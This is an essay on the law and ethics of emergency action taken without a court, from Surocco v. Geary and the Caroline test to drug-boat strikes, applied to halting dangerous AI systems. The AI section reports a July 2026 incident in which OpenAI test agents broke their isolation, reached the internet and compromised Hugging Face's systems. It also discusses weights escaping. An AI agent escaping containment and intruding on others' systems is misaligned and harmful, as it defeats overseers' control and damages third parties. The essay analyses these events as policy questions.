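# When Emergency Action Without a Court Is Justified Against a Dangerous Actor

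## What emergency action without a court is, and why it needs justifying

Emergency action without a court is coercive action taken to stop a feared harm before a judge has heard the party being coerced. The intervener, who takes the action, may be a state, an official, a company, a private person or, in principle, an AI system. The target, against whom it is taken, may be any of these too. Examples include a police officer shooting a gunman, a health inspector shutting a kitchen, an air force bombing a half-built reactor, and a ministry ordering a software company to switch off a product. In each case the intervener decides alone, on the evidence available at the time, a question that a court would normally decide after hearing both sides. Law and moral philosophy both permit some action of this kind, but its limits are hard to define in either.

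An early Californian case illustrates most of the difficulties. On 24 December 1849, as a fire spread through San Francisco, John W. Geary blew up a house and store belonging to Pascal Surocco and others to stop the fire from spreading further. Geary was the city's alcalde, a chief magistrate under the Mexican system that California had inherited, and he acted on the advice of several members of the town council. The owners were carrying out their goods and could have saved more of them, perhaps all, if nobody had stopped them. Within minutes the fire reached the site and burned on beyond it. The owners sued Geary personally for $65,000 and won $7,500 at trial, but the Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

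Chief Justice Murray held that a person who destroys a house in good faith and under "apparent necessity", to keep a fire from nearby buildings, owes the owner nothing. Otherwise, one stubborn owner could ruin a whole city. The owners' lawyer asked who would judge the necessity. Murray answered that the person on the spot must, because self-interest clouds the owner's judgement. A demolisher who cannot clearly show the necessity afterwards is liable as a trespasser. Murray admitted that irresponsible people would sometimes destroy property needlessly, and he hoped the legislature would set out a procedure and a way of paying compensation.

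Murray found the demolition necessary because the house would have burned anyway. That shows that the owners lost little besides their goods, but not that the demolition was needed to save anybody else, and the fire in fact went past. *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), which the Supreme Court of California decided in the same month, is more troubling. Referees had found that fire would not inevitably have destroyed the building that the alcalde ordered blown up, but the court held that the city was not liable. It followed that ruling in *Correas v. City of San Francisco* (1851), about a building pulled down on the mayor's order. An owner whose house might have survived could therefore recover nothing from the city, and could recover from the official only if the plea of apparent necessity failed.

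Geary's own lawyers argued that if anyone had to pay, it should be the people whose property the demolition saved, just as everyone with a stake in a sea voyage shares the loss when the crew throws some of the cargo overboard in a storm. Many philosophers would agree at least that Surocco could be owed compensation for the house even if Geary was right to blow it up. They would say that Geary had a lesser-evil justification, which permits harming someone who has done nothing to lose the right not to be harmed, because the harm prevented is much greater. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), the victim keeps that right throughout, which would explain the widespread intuition that the victim is owed compensation.

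The fire was also an unusually simple danger. Everyone could see it, and there was no accused party to hear from. A company or government accused of being dangerous will usually deny it, and may be right.

### With a statute, with a defence, or with neither

No statute authorized Geary to act. If the legislature had already done what Murray asked, the law would have named the official who could order a demolition, set the conditions for it, and given the owner a hearing later. An official who acts under such a statute has to show afterwards only that she stayed within her powers, not that the emergency excused her from the ordinary law.

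An intervener acting without a statute may still have a legal defence, such as self-defence, defence of another person, or necessity, which is the plea that breaking the law was the only way to avert something worse. No statute had given Geary his task, so he had to rely on such a defence. The court merely declined to make him pay damages once the evidence supported him, and he would have owed them himself if it had not.

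Some emergency action has neither kind of legal cover but may still be morally right. Suppose an engineer knows that a dam will fail next spring, has warned everyone with the power to repair it, and finally wrecks the sluice gates to drain the reservoir. A court may well decide that the defence of necessity does not apply to a danger months away and convict her, even though she saved several thousand people downstream.

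Legal and moral verdicts can also differ in the other direction. Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, reports the legal theorist Mitchell Berman's observation that criminal law does not treat civil disobedience as justified, even where it is morally permissible. Berman also observes that the law does justify a householder who uses force on an old, deranged and disabled intruder when the householder could simply have retreated. A ruling that an intervener acted lawfully is therefore evidence about the morality of the act, but does not settle it.

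### What a court would have added

A. V. Dicey, the Victorian constitutional lawyer, held that the law may make a person suffer "in body or goods" only for a breach of law established before the ordinary courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) points out that this principle, read literally, would rule out much everyday regulation. It would certainly have barred Geary from destroying Surocco's property with gunpowder, because Surocco had broken no law.

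Ordinary courts mostly provide procedure. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron lists ten safeguards that should come before any government imposes a penalty, a stigma or a serious loss. They include an impartial tribunal, an independent judge, a lawyer and time to prepare, the chance to confront witnesses and present evidence, reasons that respond to the arguments, and some right of appeal. These safeguards require notice, because people cannot prepare an answer to an accusation they have not heard.

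Notice and a hearing catch mistakes that only the target can correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence retells Jeff McMahan's example of a homeowner who has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, unaware of the escape, rings her doorbell to ask for the telephone after his car breaks down nearby, and she takes aim at him with a shotgun. She is acting in good faith and, given her evidence, is not to blame, but asking the twin a few questions would reveal her mistake.

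An impartial judge guards against a different problem, that interveners tend to have something at stake. Murray noticed that the owner's interest clouded his judgement, but a man whose shop stands next door also has an interest in the demolition. Officials have reputations and enemies, and companies have competitors. Requiring interveners to write down their reasons helps because a pretext is harder to maintain when somebody else will read it. The legal theorist Lon Fuller, whom Waldron quotes, believed that having to explain decisions generally pulls them "toward goodness". This is more a hunch about human nature than a finding, but it is a reasonable one.

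Waldron adds an argument that does not depend on error. Applying a norm to a person, he writes, is not like deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", because a person has a point of view and a hearing takes account of it. The detainees at Guantanamo Bay, the American prison camp in Cuba, made this complaint when they asked to appear before a proper tribunal, answer the evidence against them and have someone argue their side. Even a detainee whom a tribunal would have decided to hold lost something by not being heard.

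These safeguards take time, and they deliberately favor the accused. Dicey cited the old adage that it is better for ten criminals to escape than for one innocent person to be convicted. That bias is sensible when deciding whether to punish a past crime, but much less obviously so when the person who escapes is about to blow up a train. The case for acting without a court rests on this difference, so the ordinary reasons for a hearing apply in full once the danger has passed or if there was time to go to a judge.

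### Punishment, vigilantism, civil disobedience and war

Emergency action aims to prevent a harm, whereas punishment responds to a wrong already done. Emergency action is therefore justified only while the threat lasts. A guard may shoot a man who is reaching for a detonator, but may not shoot him an hour later, when he is in handcuffs, for having reached for it. For the same reason, the target's liability is separate from its guilt and from whether it deserves to suffer. Liability here means that the target, through its own conduct, has lost the right not to be harmed in defence of others.

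A vigilante takes over the court's job of punishing. Thorburn gives the example of a prison official who administers a punishment before the court has passed sentence. The law treats her as a vigilante even if the court later imposes the same punishment, and although carrying out punishments is her job. Someone who intervenes to prevent harm can become a vigilante by continuing after the danger is over, or by choosing a measure harsher than prevention requires, to teach the target a lesson.

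Civil disobedience means openly breaking the law to change a law or policy. When it succeeds, it does so by persuading other people. Protesters who sit down at the gates of a chemical plant are trying to persuade others. If they cut the power because they believe a tank is about to burst, they are attempting emergency action, which needs a different defence.

War is sustained fighting between states or organised armed groups. It has its own law, which allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers who pose no threat at that moment. A single air raid on another state's weapons plant is hard to classify, because the attacker calls it a limited act of prevention and the state it hits may well call it the start of a war.

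### Justification, excuse and legitimacy

An intervener who is called to account can offer a justification or an excuse. The philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) illustrated the difference with a dropped tea-tray. Someone who explains that "an emotional storm was about to break out" is offering a justification, because they accept that they dropped the tray but deny that it was a bad thing to do. "There was a wasp" is an excuse, which admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. Geary offered a justification, but he would have needed an excuse if he had blown up the wrong house in a panic. The rule about apparent necessity blurs the line somewhat, since it also protects someone who reasonably but wrongly believed that a demolition was needed.

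Legitimacy is a further question about whether the intervener has the standing to decide for everyone affected. Suppose a fire chief is working out which house to demolish to stop a fire from spreading, and a neighbour blows up the right one with gunpowder before the chief gives the order. The demolition was justified on its merits, but the neighbour didn't have the standing to make that decision.

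Legal theorists disagree about whether the law should separate the merits of an action from the standing of the person who takes it. Paul Robinson, as Thorburn describes his view, considers only the conduct and counts it as justified if it prevents more harm than it causes. Thorburn replies that every legal justification includes a decision by somebody with the power to make it. On his account, an ordinary citizen who acts in an emergency is temporarily a public official, and a court should ask whether that person had the power to decide and used it reasonably, rather than decide the whole matter afresh. The neighbour with the gunpowder would presumably have no legal justification, however well he chose the house. For moral purposes, it seems better to keep merits and standing apart because the remedies differ. If the demolition was wrong on its merits, the owner has been wronged and has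 a claim. If the neighbour only lacked standing, the complaint is that he acted without it and that others may feel free to do the same.

### The conditions that recur

Courts and philosophers rarely set out the same list, but most of what they require falls under eight headings.

- There is an unjust threat, meaning that the target will inflict or help to inflict a harm that it has no right to inflict.
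- The harm is imminent, that is, about to happen.
- The action is necessary, in that no less harmful means would do well enough.
- Whoever suffers from the action is liable to it, or else the intervener has a lesser-evil justification for harming someone who is not.
- The harm done is proportionate to the harm prevented, with a much stricter limit where it falls on people who are not liable.
- The intervener has adequate evidence, at the time of acting, that the danger is real.
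- The intervener has the authority to decide and to act.
- Later review follows, in which an independent body examines the act and can reverse it, punish abuse or award compensation.

*Surocco v. Geary* meets some of these conditions better than others. The owners threatened nobody and had done nothing to make themselves liable to harm, so Geary could justify his action only as the lesser evil. The danger was plainly imminent. Courts did review his action, but this took more than three years.

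### What there is to stop in an AI system

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that people wrote. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers stored in files. Anyone with those files and enough suitable computers can run the model. The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is whoever runs the model or builds a service on it, either the developer or one of thousands of customers.

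An intervener could target the running model, its weights, an operator or the developer. Halting the running model ends what it is doing now, but someone with a copy of the weights can start it again elsewhere. Deleting the weights prevents that only if no other copy exists. A measure against one operator ends a single dangerous use without affecting other users. A measure against the developer can remove a model from all its users at once, as when a United States order led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026. Measures also differ in how much they destroy. An off-switch suspends a system and preserves its weights and state so that reviewers can later restore it, while a kill-switch destroys the system.

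The choice is harder with AI agents, which act in the world rather than only producing text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an agent as a model joined to software tools, login credentials, rented computers and human users. Different parties control these components, and stopping one may leave the activity running through another. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, and until then a court would have had no identified defendant.

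## How near the danger must be, and whether milder means remain

The most quoted legal test of how near a danger must be comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a small American steamer. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, now Ontario, were holding Navy Island in the Niagara River, and the *Caroline* was bringing them men and supplies from New York State. On the night of 29 December, a British party rowed across the river, boarded the steamer at its mooring on the American shore, drove off the people on board, set it on fire and set it adrift toward Niagara Falls. At least one American, Amos Durfee, died in the raid.

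In May 1838 Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, demanded redress, saying that another power's armed forces had violated American sovereignty in the burning. According to Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*, he also alleged that the lieutenant governor of Upper Canada had known of the plan and approved it. The dispute resumed in 1840, when New York arrested McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, for Durfee's murder. Britain replied that the raid had been a public act of self-defence, for which no individual should stand trial.

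In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, set out what Britain would have to prove. Under his test, one state may enter another's territory in self-defence only when the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", as worded in the encyclopedia article *Caroline affair*. Webster repeated the test in 1842 to Lord Ashburton, the envoy Britain had sent to settle its disputes with the United States.

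"Instant" means that the danger must be pressing now, not at the end of the winter. "Overwhelming" means that it must be grave, which excludes injuries that a state could endure and complain about afterwards. "No choice of means" is the condition of necessity. To meet it, Webster demanded proof that warning the people on board would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the vessel would not have been enough. "No moment for deliberation" excludes an attack planned at leisure, and explains why the attacker consulted nobody else. Taken literally, it would exclude almost every organised operation, including this one, since the British had to collect boats and volunteers first. Webster also required that the raiders do nothing unreasonable or excessive, even if they were right to come.

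Ashburton accepted the test and argued that the raid passed it. He wrote that the party had expected to find the steamer on the British side of the river, had chosen to attack at night to spare lives, and had burned the vessel because the current was too strong to bring it away. He expressed regret that Britain had not apologised at once. Webster accepted this and dropped the matter, so the two governments agreed on the wording of the test but never on whether the raid had met it.

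The political scientist Tom Nichols wrote in 2008 that the test was still an accepted part of international law. Lawyers dispute whether it is strict enough, and the legal theorist Ferzan notes in *Defending Imminence* (2004) that some of them hold that a state must wait until an attack has actually occurred. Criminal law in most American states imposes a similar requirement on individuals, who may use force only against an imminent attack. The most persistent critics of the requirement have focused on its use in criminal law.

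### The captive and the guard

The criminal-law scholar Paul Robinson imagined a kidnapper who locks a man up and announces that he will kill him in a week. The kidnapper brings food each morning, and the captive can escape only by killing him then. If the captive has to wait until his own death is imminent, the kidnapper will be standing over him with a knife, and the captive will probably lose.

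Robinson concluded that the captive may act as early as an effective defence requires. The philosopher and lawyer Allhoff (2019) defends the same conclusion at length in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*.

1. Force in self-defence is justified when it is the only way to stop an unlawful attack.
2. The time remaining before an attack matters only because time usually brings other ways out, such as police protection or flight.
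3. In some cases time will bring no other way out, and will take away the one means of defence that the victim has.
4. Nobody is obliged to wait for a certain death at an attacker's hands merely because it is some days off.
5. Imminence is therefore only a sign of necessity. Where the two conflict, necessity should decide, and the victim may act in the last window, the last moment at which the harm can still be prevented.

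Allhoff supports the second premise by rereading cases that defendants lost because courts found that the danger was not imminent. A Nebraska prisoner named Schroeder stabbed a sleeping cellmate who had threatened to sexually assault him that night to collect a gambling debt. An Alaskan fisherman named Ha shot a man in the back the morning after the man had come at him with a hammer and threatened to kill him. Allhoff points out that the courts could instead have ruled against them because Schroeder could have gone to the warden again and Ha to the police. The hardest case is Judy Norman's. She was a North Carolina woman who shot her husband in his sleep after years of torture. Allhoff isn't sure that she should have lost, but he thinks the real dispute was over whether she could have left, which is a question about necessity.

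Allhoff has to invent cases for the third premise. A hiker sees that his enemy is about to push him into a pit, where he will die of exposure in two days. An astronaut on a spacewalk, with two days of air in his suit, sees a colleague about to cut his tether. The hiker and the astronaut each have a pistol. Allhoff would let both of them shoot, although neither death is imminent.

These examples don't quite support his point. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, distinguishes an imminent attack from an imminent harm. Somebody about to fire a painless ray gun that will kill you in ten years is attacking you now. So are the enemy at the edge of the pit and the colleague reaching for the tether. Steinhoff says the same of the kidnapper, because locking a person up is an attack that lasts as long as the door stays shut. Jeff McMahan, who uses a similar example of a gang that imprisons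 a family overnight, replies that a short captivity would not by itself justify killing anyone, so the murders the gang plans must be part of the justification. That seems right, but Steinhoff can still say that the captor, unlike a man who is only plotting at home, has already begun his attack.

A better example comes from the commentary on the Model Penal Code, a model statute American lawyers wrote for state legislatures to copy. The code requires force to be "immediately necessary", and its drafters explained that a person may stop an assailant from leaving to fetch reinforcements. In Allhoff's version, a prisoner in a locked cell has a pistol with one bullet, and a woman is walking off to fetch twenty attackers. If somebody else locked the door, she has not yet attacked anyone, but the prisoner will have no later chance to stop her.

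The legal scholar Christopher also argues, in *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement*, that it is unfair to make defenders wait for the attacker's first move. Such a rule protects only people who are much faster than their attackers, and attackers tend to choose slower victims. Nor does an imminent threat prove that force is needed, since the gun may be a toy or the attacker may relent just before firing. Christopher would therefore treat imminence as usually good evidence that force is needed, but not as a condition for using it.

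Robinson noticed that the Model Penal Code's wording might require the captive to wait until the last morning on which he could act, which could be too late. Suppose hunger is weakening him, and his chance of overpowering the guard is 80% today but 70% tomorrow. Waiting a day improves his chance of survival only if the police have more than a one-in-three chance of finding him in the meantime. If the guard's life matters at all, a somewhat smaller chance of rescue might still oblige him to wait. The last window is therefore the last opportunity with a reasonable chance of success, which may come well before the last possible one.

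### What is lost by acting early

People who plan to do harm can change their minds before they act. The criminal-law scholar Joshua Dressler, whom Ferzan quotes, objects that human beings are the "wild cards" in any prediction, so a harm that looks inevitable weeks ahead often isn't. Steinhoff adds that a person who has drawn a gun and is about to fire is carrying out an intention almost automatically and will rarely stop. Someone who plans a murder for next month still has a month to reconsider.

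Christopher answers that a law meant only to avoid mistakes would make defenders wait until the attack is under way. The law doesn't require this because too many victims would die, and he thinks the same reason counts against making defenders wait until an attack is imminent. But this shows only that the imminence rule is a compromise between avoiding mistakes and saving victims. Allowing force a week earlier would put far more people who would never have attacked at risk than allowing it a second earlier, and a defender acting a week ahead has much less evidence to tell them from real attackers.

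Steinhoff thinks the imminence requirement mainly protects innocent people whom a frightened defender mistakes for attackers, as when McMahan's homeowner mistakes a murderer's twin for the murderer. He still thinks a threatened person may sometimes act before the last second. Following German law, he distinguishes self-defence, which requires an attack that is imminent or under way, from a "justifying defensive emergency", which covers more distant threats. Someone who relies on the emergency justification must accept some additional risk to spare the target and meet a tighter limit on the harm done.

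Steinhoff illustrates this with Dave, who has bought a gun to murder you in two weeks and has gone to bed. Shooting him in his sleep would almost certainly save you, and locking him up until the authorities arrive would save you nine times in ten. Steinhoff thinks you might have to accept an extra risk of 2% or 5%, though perhaps not 10%, to avoid killing him. He also thinks Dave could justifiably defend himself if he woke to find you standing over him, whereas a man already shooting at you could not justifiably shoot back when you defended yourself. Someone who intervenes early should therefore expect resistance and cannot treat it as proof of guilt.

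George Fletcher, another criminal-law theorist, argues that the imminence requirement has a political purpose. The state normally has a monopoly of force, and private people regain the right to use it only when an attack is so close that the police can't intervene. He and Jens David Ohlin add that the attack must be visible to others, so that the community can tell the defender from the aggressor. Ferzan replies that this is another argument about necessity. If the police have repeatedly failed a battered woman, Fletcher's reasoning should allow her to act before the next attack, but he rejects such pleas. His argument also needs adjusting when the state itself intervenes. A ministry that shuts down a company acts before a judge has ruled, so the test should be how long a judge would take, rather than whether the police can intervene. If a court could sit tomorrow, an attack expected in two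 weeks doesn't justify bypassing it.

Ferzan herself defends the imminence requirement on different grounds. She thinks that self-defence is a right to respond to aggression, and that aggression begins with an imminent attack. Without the requirement, she argues, one could kill people who have not yet formed any hostile intention. In her example, adapted from Larry Alexander, B is having an affair with the wife of his friend A, who is jealous and very quick with a gun. B reasonably expects that A will eventually find out and kill him before he can defend himself. If need were all that mattered, B would be permitted to shoot A today. Allhoff doubts that this would be necessary, since B could move to another state, but accepts that B may shoot if it is.

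That is hard to believe because A has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, and so is not liable to be killed. B could therefore justify killing him only as the lesser evil, and taking one life to save another is not a lesser evil. The last window can replace imminence as a limit on timing, as long as the target must still have made itself liable to harm through its own conduct.

Ferzan also gives a numerical example of the trade-off in acting early. There is a 30% chance that A will try to kill B. B has a 70% chance of stopping him by striking now, but only a 30% chance if he waits and A attacks. Striking now cuts B's risk of death from 21% to 9%, but there is a 70% chance that A would have left him alone. Whether a 30% probability of attack could ever be high enough is a separate question about evidence, but the example at least shows that the drop in B's chance of stopping A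 does not by itself settle whether he may strike now.

### Comparing means by harm and by risk

On the simplest account of necessity, a defensive harm is necessary if the defender could not have stopped the threat by doing less harm. A defender who can save himself by breaking an attacker's leg may not kill her. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks this account is inadequate and rebuilds it in stages in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012).

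He first considers whose harm to count. If shooting an attacker in the arm or the leg would stop her equally well, but a bullet aimed at the leg might also hit a bystander, the defender has to aim at the arm. The account must therefore include everyone the defence might injure. It must also weight their injuries, because harm to a bystander is worse than the same harm to an attacker.

Lazar judges whether force was necessary by what a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would have believed. Suppose a defender shoots an attacker dead, not knowing that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. An omniscient observer would call the killing unnecessary, but by that standard almost every killing in self-defence is unnecessary, since a shot at exactly the right angle would nearly always have stopped the attacker without killing him. Lazar also counts risks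 of harm, so throwing a grenade when a single rifle shot would do is wrong even if by luck nobody else gets hurt.

The largest change concerns the chance of success. A defender can either disarm his attacker, which would break her rib and have a 50% chance of saving his life, or shoot her dead, which would have a 90% chance. If necessity required the mildest means with some chance of working, he would have to disarm her even if that had only a 10% chance of saving him. If it allowed the most effective proportionate means, he could kill her even if disarming her would work 85% of the time. Lazar finds both results unacceptable, and any fixed threshold between the two rules is open to the same objections.

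His solution is to compare the options in pairs. A defensive harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with every less harmful option, the extra risk it removes from the prospective victims justifies the extra weighted risk it imposes. If one measure inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14, the second is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more.

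The same method works for measures against a company. Suppose somebody is using an online service to prepare an attack that will cause 1,000 units of harm if nobody intervenes. The authorities can suspend the service or destroy the servers it runs on.

| Measure | Harm it does | Chance that the attack still happens | Expected harm from the attack | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
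| Suspend the service | 10 | 10% | 100 | 110 |
| Destroy the servers | 200 | 5% | 50 | 250 |

Destroying the servers is more likely to work than suspension, and it is far better than doing nothing. It is still unnecessary, because it does 190 more units of harm than suspension and prevents only 50 more. An official could truthfully say that it halves the remaining risk, but that reduction should be weighed against the extra harm it does.

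Destruction would become necessary if the attack would do more than 3,800 units of damage, because the extra five percentage points of safety would then outweigh the extra 190 units of damage from destroying the servers. It would also be necessary if the owner were so clearly liable that his losses counted for about a quarter of their face value or less, though that discount could not apply to innocent customers with data on the same machines. The table leaves out one advantage of suspension: the authorities can still destroy the servers later. If they would notice half of the failures of suspension in time to do so, the expected total for suspending first falls from 110 to about 73.

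Lazar acknowledges that such precision is never available in practice. His formula identifies what an intervener should compare, but the weights, such as how much a stranger's injury counts against an attacker's, have to come from elsewhere. The formula also connects necessity with proportionality, because doing nothing is normally one of the alternatives, and a measure fails if it does more harm than it is worth compared with doing nothing.

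Steinhoff thinks Lazar is too kind to attackers. If a defender would certainly survive by shooting an attacker, but would survive only 99 times in 100 by using a taser, then a law requiring the taser would lead to one innocent death for every hundred such attacks. A defender may kill a hundred murderers to save his own life, so Steinhoff asks why he may not kill one to remove a 1% risk of death. Steinhoff defends the German rule, under which a defender must choose the mildest means only from among those that offer the safest result.

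This objection is serious when the attacker is plainly guilty and already attacking, but it is much weaker in the cases that matter most here. Steinhoff himself requires defenders to accept some risk when the threat is distant, and in Steinhoff (2015), *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, he explains the ban on unnecessary force as a precaution to protect innocent people whom a defender may have misjudged. An intervener who acts at the last opportunity, long before any attack, is the most likely to have misjudged someone. On either account, such an intervener should first consider suspending the service.

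### The 2011 white paper

The US Justice Department stretched both conditions in a white paper dated November 2011 and leaked to the press in 2013. It set out when the government could lawfully kill an American citizen abroad who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an associated force. A drone had killed one such citizen, the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, in Yemen in September 2011. The department required that an informed, high-level official find that the person posed an imminent threat of violent attack, that capture be infeasible, and that the operation obey the law of war.

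The department then redefined "imminent" so that the official did not need clear evidence that a specific attack would take place in the immediate future. It argued that al-Qaeda was continually planning attacks, and that the government might not know of every plot or get another chance to strike the planner. An official could therefore consider the "window of opportunity". If the person had recently taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat, and nothing suggested that he had given them up, his place in the organisation would support the conclusion that the threat was still imminent.

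Part of this is the last-window argument under another name. Someone who plans bombings from a remote valley may be within reach for an hour and then vanish for a year, so a rule that forbids action until the bomb is on the plane would make little sense. Christopher, writing about targeted killing in general, thought its defenders would have to broaden or abandon the imminence requirement. He left open whether the killings would then be justified.

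But a last-window test would require evidence that this was probably the last good chance to prevent a harm that was otherwise likely. The department instead presumed, from the man's role and recent past, that he was still a danger. This presumption also makes Dressler's point about changes of mind count against the target, because someone who has quietly lost interest can still be lawfully targeted unless the officials learn of it. And calling a danger with no particular date "imminent" makes the claim sound stronger than the evidence for it.

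The capture condition was better in principle. The department said that the government must keep checking whether capture had become possible, and it counted capture as infeasible if, for example, the host country refused consent or the attempt would put American personnel at undue risk. Lazar's account also permits officials to weigh the danger to soldiers when considering the milder means. But much depends on how officials interpret "undue", since an official who treats almost any risk to a soldier as undue will nearly always find capture infeasible.

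### The strikes on alleged drug boats

Until September 2025 the US Coast Guard and other law-enforcement agencies intercepted suspected drug boats at sea, and the people on board went to court as criminal defendants. The military then began blowing up the boats. On 30 November 2026 it killed six people in the Caribbean in its 73rd disclosed strike. The Associated Press counts at least 246 dead in total, and UPI at least 249, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026).

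President Trump justifies the strikes by saying that the United States is in an armed conflict with Latin American cartels. *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that a classified legal opinion from 2025 treats members of at least two dozen cartels and other suspected traffickers, on a secret list, as enemy combatants. The administration also calls the strikes lawful self-defence against groups that smuggle drugs into the country.

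The claim of armed conflict matters more, because the law of war would not ordinarily bar the strikes just because the danger was not imminent or arrest was possible. Some members of Congress and legal experts reply that Congress has not authorised such a war and that the strikes amount to murdering civilians. Ben Saul, a United Nations special rapporteur, called the attacks unlawful in September 2026 and said they plausibly amount to crimes against humanity, according to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026).

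If there is no armed conflict, the claim of self-defence has to meet the usual conditions, and it is hard to see how it can. A speedboat carrying cocaine is not about to attack anyone, and the harm would come weeks later and hundreds of miles away, after dealers had sold the drug and people had chosen to take it. The authorities also have other ways to stop the drugs, since they can follow the boat, board it, or seize the cargo on land. Some of the claimed harm comes from drugs that take a different route. DNA India's *Six killed after US forces strike narco-trafficking vessel in Caribbean* (2026) notes that smugglers typically bring fentanyl, which causes many of the overdose deaths, overland from Mexico.

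Necessity is harder to establish, because milder means are still in use. Bertrand reports that the Coast Guard has kept stopping boats and seizing drugs without lethal force in the same eastern Pacific waters where the military was killing crews. The administration calls the strikes a necessary escalation to stem the flow of drugs. Interception did not end the trade, and some boats no doubt escape the cutters. But Lazar's test depends on how much additional harm the killings prevent, and the government has offered little evidence that they prevent any.

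Events on 30 December 2025 further weaken the case for lethal strikes. The military destroyed one of three boats and killed three people. The Maritime Executive's *Search Launched for Four Survivors After U.S. Strike on Three Drug Boats* (2025) describes how the crews of the other two jumped overboard and swam clear before the military sank their empty boats and called the Coast Guard to look for survivors. The military could therefore destroy a boat and its cargo without killing the crew. Those crews had just watched the first boat explode, and a shot across the bow might not have persuaded them to leave so quickly. Still, Webster asked Britain to show that a warning would have been useless, and the same question applies to these strikes.

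In the first attack, on 2 September 2025, the military struck a second time and killed two survivors. CBS News' *1 killed, 2 survive U.S. strike on boat in eastern Pacific* reports that some lawmakers asked whether this was a war crime. The survivors were in the water beside a wrecked boat and were no longer delivering drugs, so on the self-defence account they no longer posed a threat.

Boarding a boat also gives its crew a chance to correct a mistaken suspicion. The military has shown no evidence that any of the boats carried drugs, and says it cannot discuss its sources for operational security reasons. In November 2026, Ecuadorian fishermen sued in federal court in Pittsburgh, alleging that two armed drones from an American vessel had hit their boat in March and severely burned two of the 17 crewmen. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband, according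 to Freedom Bunker. The families of two Trinidadian men killed in October 2025 had already sued for wrongful death.

### Dangers with no visible last moment

A speedboat has a known course and a speed that officers can measure, but a dangerous AI system may give no such indication of how much time is left. The harm might follow from a thief copying the model's weights, which could take minutes and leave little trace. It might also follow from an agent getting out of its test environment, which the developer might discover only afterwards, as OpenAI did in July 2026. In either case, the last chance to prevent the harm could pass while everything still looked normal.

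A strict imminence rule would fail in such a case, because the danger becomes visible only when it is too late to act. A loose last-window rule would allow too much. If nobody can see when the window closes, an intervener can always say that it may be closing now, whichever company is involved. The white paper's presumption of a continuing threat shows the result of such a loose rule.

A usable test would require the intervener to name the event after which a court could no longer prevent the harm. For example, the intervener could say that the company will publish the model's weights on Friday, or that an intruder has administrator access and is copying files. Saying that the model is becoming too powerful would not be enough, because it doesn't identify an event. The intervener would also have to give reasons for expecting the event before a judge could hear the case, and some evidence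 that the harm would follow from it.

Whether emergency action without a court is justified depends partly on how long a hearing would take to arrange. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the weights escape, that an escape would lead to an attack causing 1,000 units of harm, and that suspending the model causes 10 units of harm however short the suspension. If a court needs ten days, the chance of an escape before the hearing is about 9.6%, so the expected harm from waiting is about 96 units, far more than the harm from suspension. If a judge can sit tomorrow, the expected harm from waiting is 10 units, the same as from suspension, and there is no longer a reason to act without the judge. A government that wants to act without a court less often could therefore appoint judges who are available at night and understand the technology.

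The less certain an intervener is about when the last chance to act will come, the stronger the case for a step that keeps later chances open, such as cutting a system's network access, forbidding new copies, or suspending it with its weights preserved. Destroying the weights needs a much more specific argument, namely that a suspended copy is likely to escape before anyone can decide what to do with it. Even a suspension should lapse on a fixed date unless the intervener can again name the event it is meant to prevent. Otherwise, the same uncertainty could justify keeping the system off for years.

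## Who may be harmed, and how much

Suspending a dangerous AI service, even at the right moment, cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong and may cause people at the company to lose their jobs. Whether an intervener may impose those losses depends partly on who is liable to them, and philosophers disagree about what conduct makes a person liable.

Philosophers test their views on who may be harmed against stock cases, three of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the first, a jealous man is trying to murder his rival, who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. In the second, a careful driver in a well-kept car loses control through no fault of her own and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car with her in it. In the third, the wind blows a woman down a well with a man trapped at the bottom. She will crush him and survive unless he vaporises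 her with a ray gun. Almost everyone except strict pacifists agrees that the rival may kill his attacker, but philosophers disagree about the other two cases.

### Four accounts of liability

Ferzan, who defended the imminence requirement, holds that people are liable only for unjust threats they are to blame for. On this account the murderer is liable, but the driver, who took every reasonable care, and the falling person, who did nothing, are not. The main objection is that this protects too many people from defensive force. Many readers think that the pedestrian may blow up the car and that the man in the well may fire. If they are right, and killing one person to save another requires the first to be liable, then liability cannot require blame.

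Judith Jarvis Thomson goes furthest the other way, holding that a person is liable if she will violate somebody's right unless she is stopped, whether or not she can help it. The falling person has no right to kill the man in the well, so she has a duty not to, and she will fail in that duty when she lands on him. All three people are therefore liable. Critics reply that a falling stone has no right to kill anyone either, yet nobody thinks stones violate rights. Thomson can answer that only moral agents have duties, and that people sometimes fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone forgets a lunch she promised to attend.

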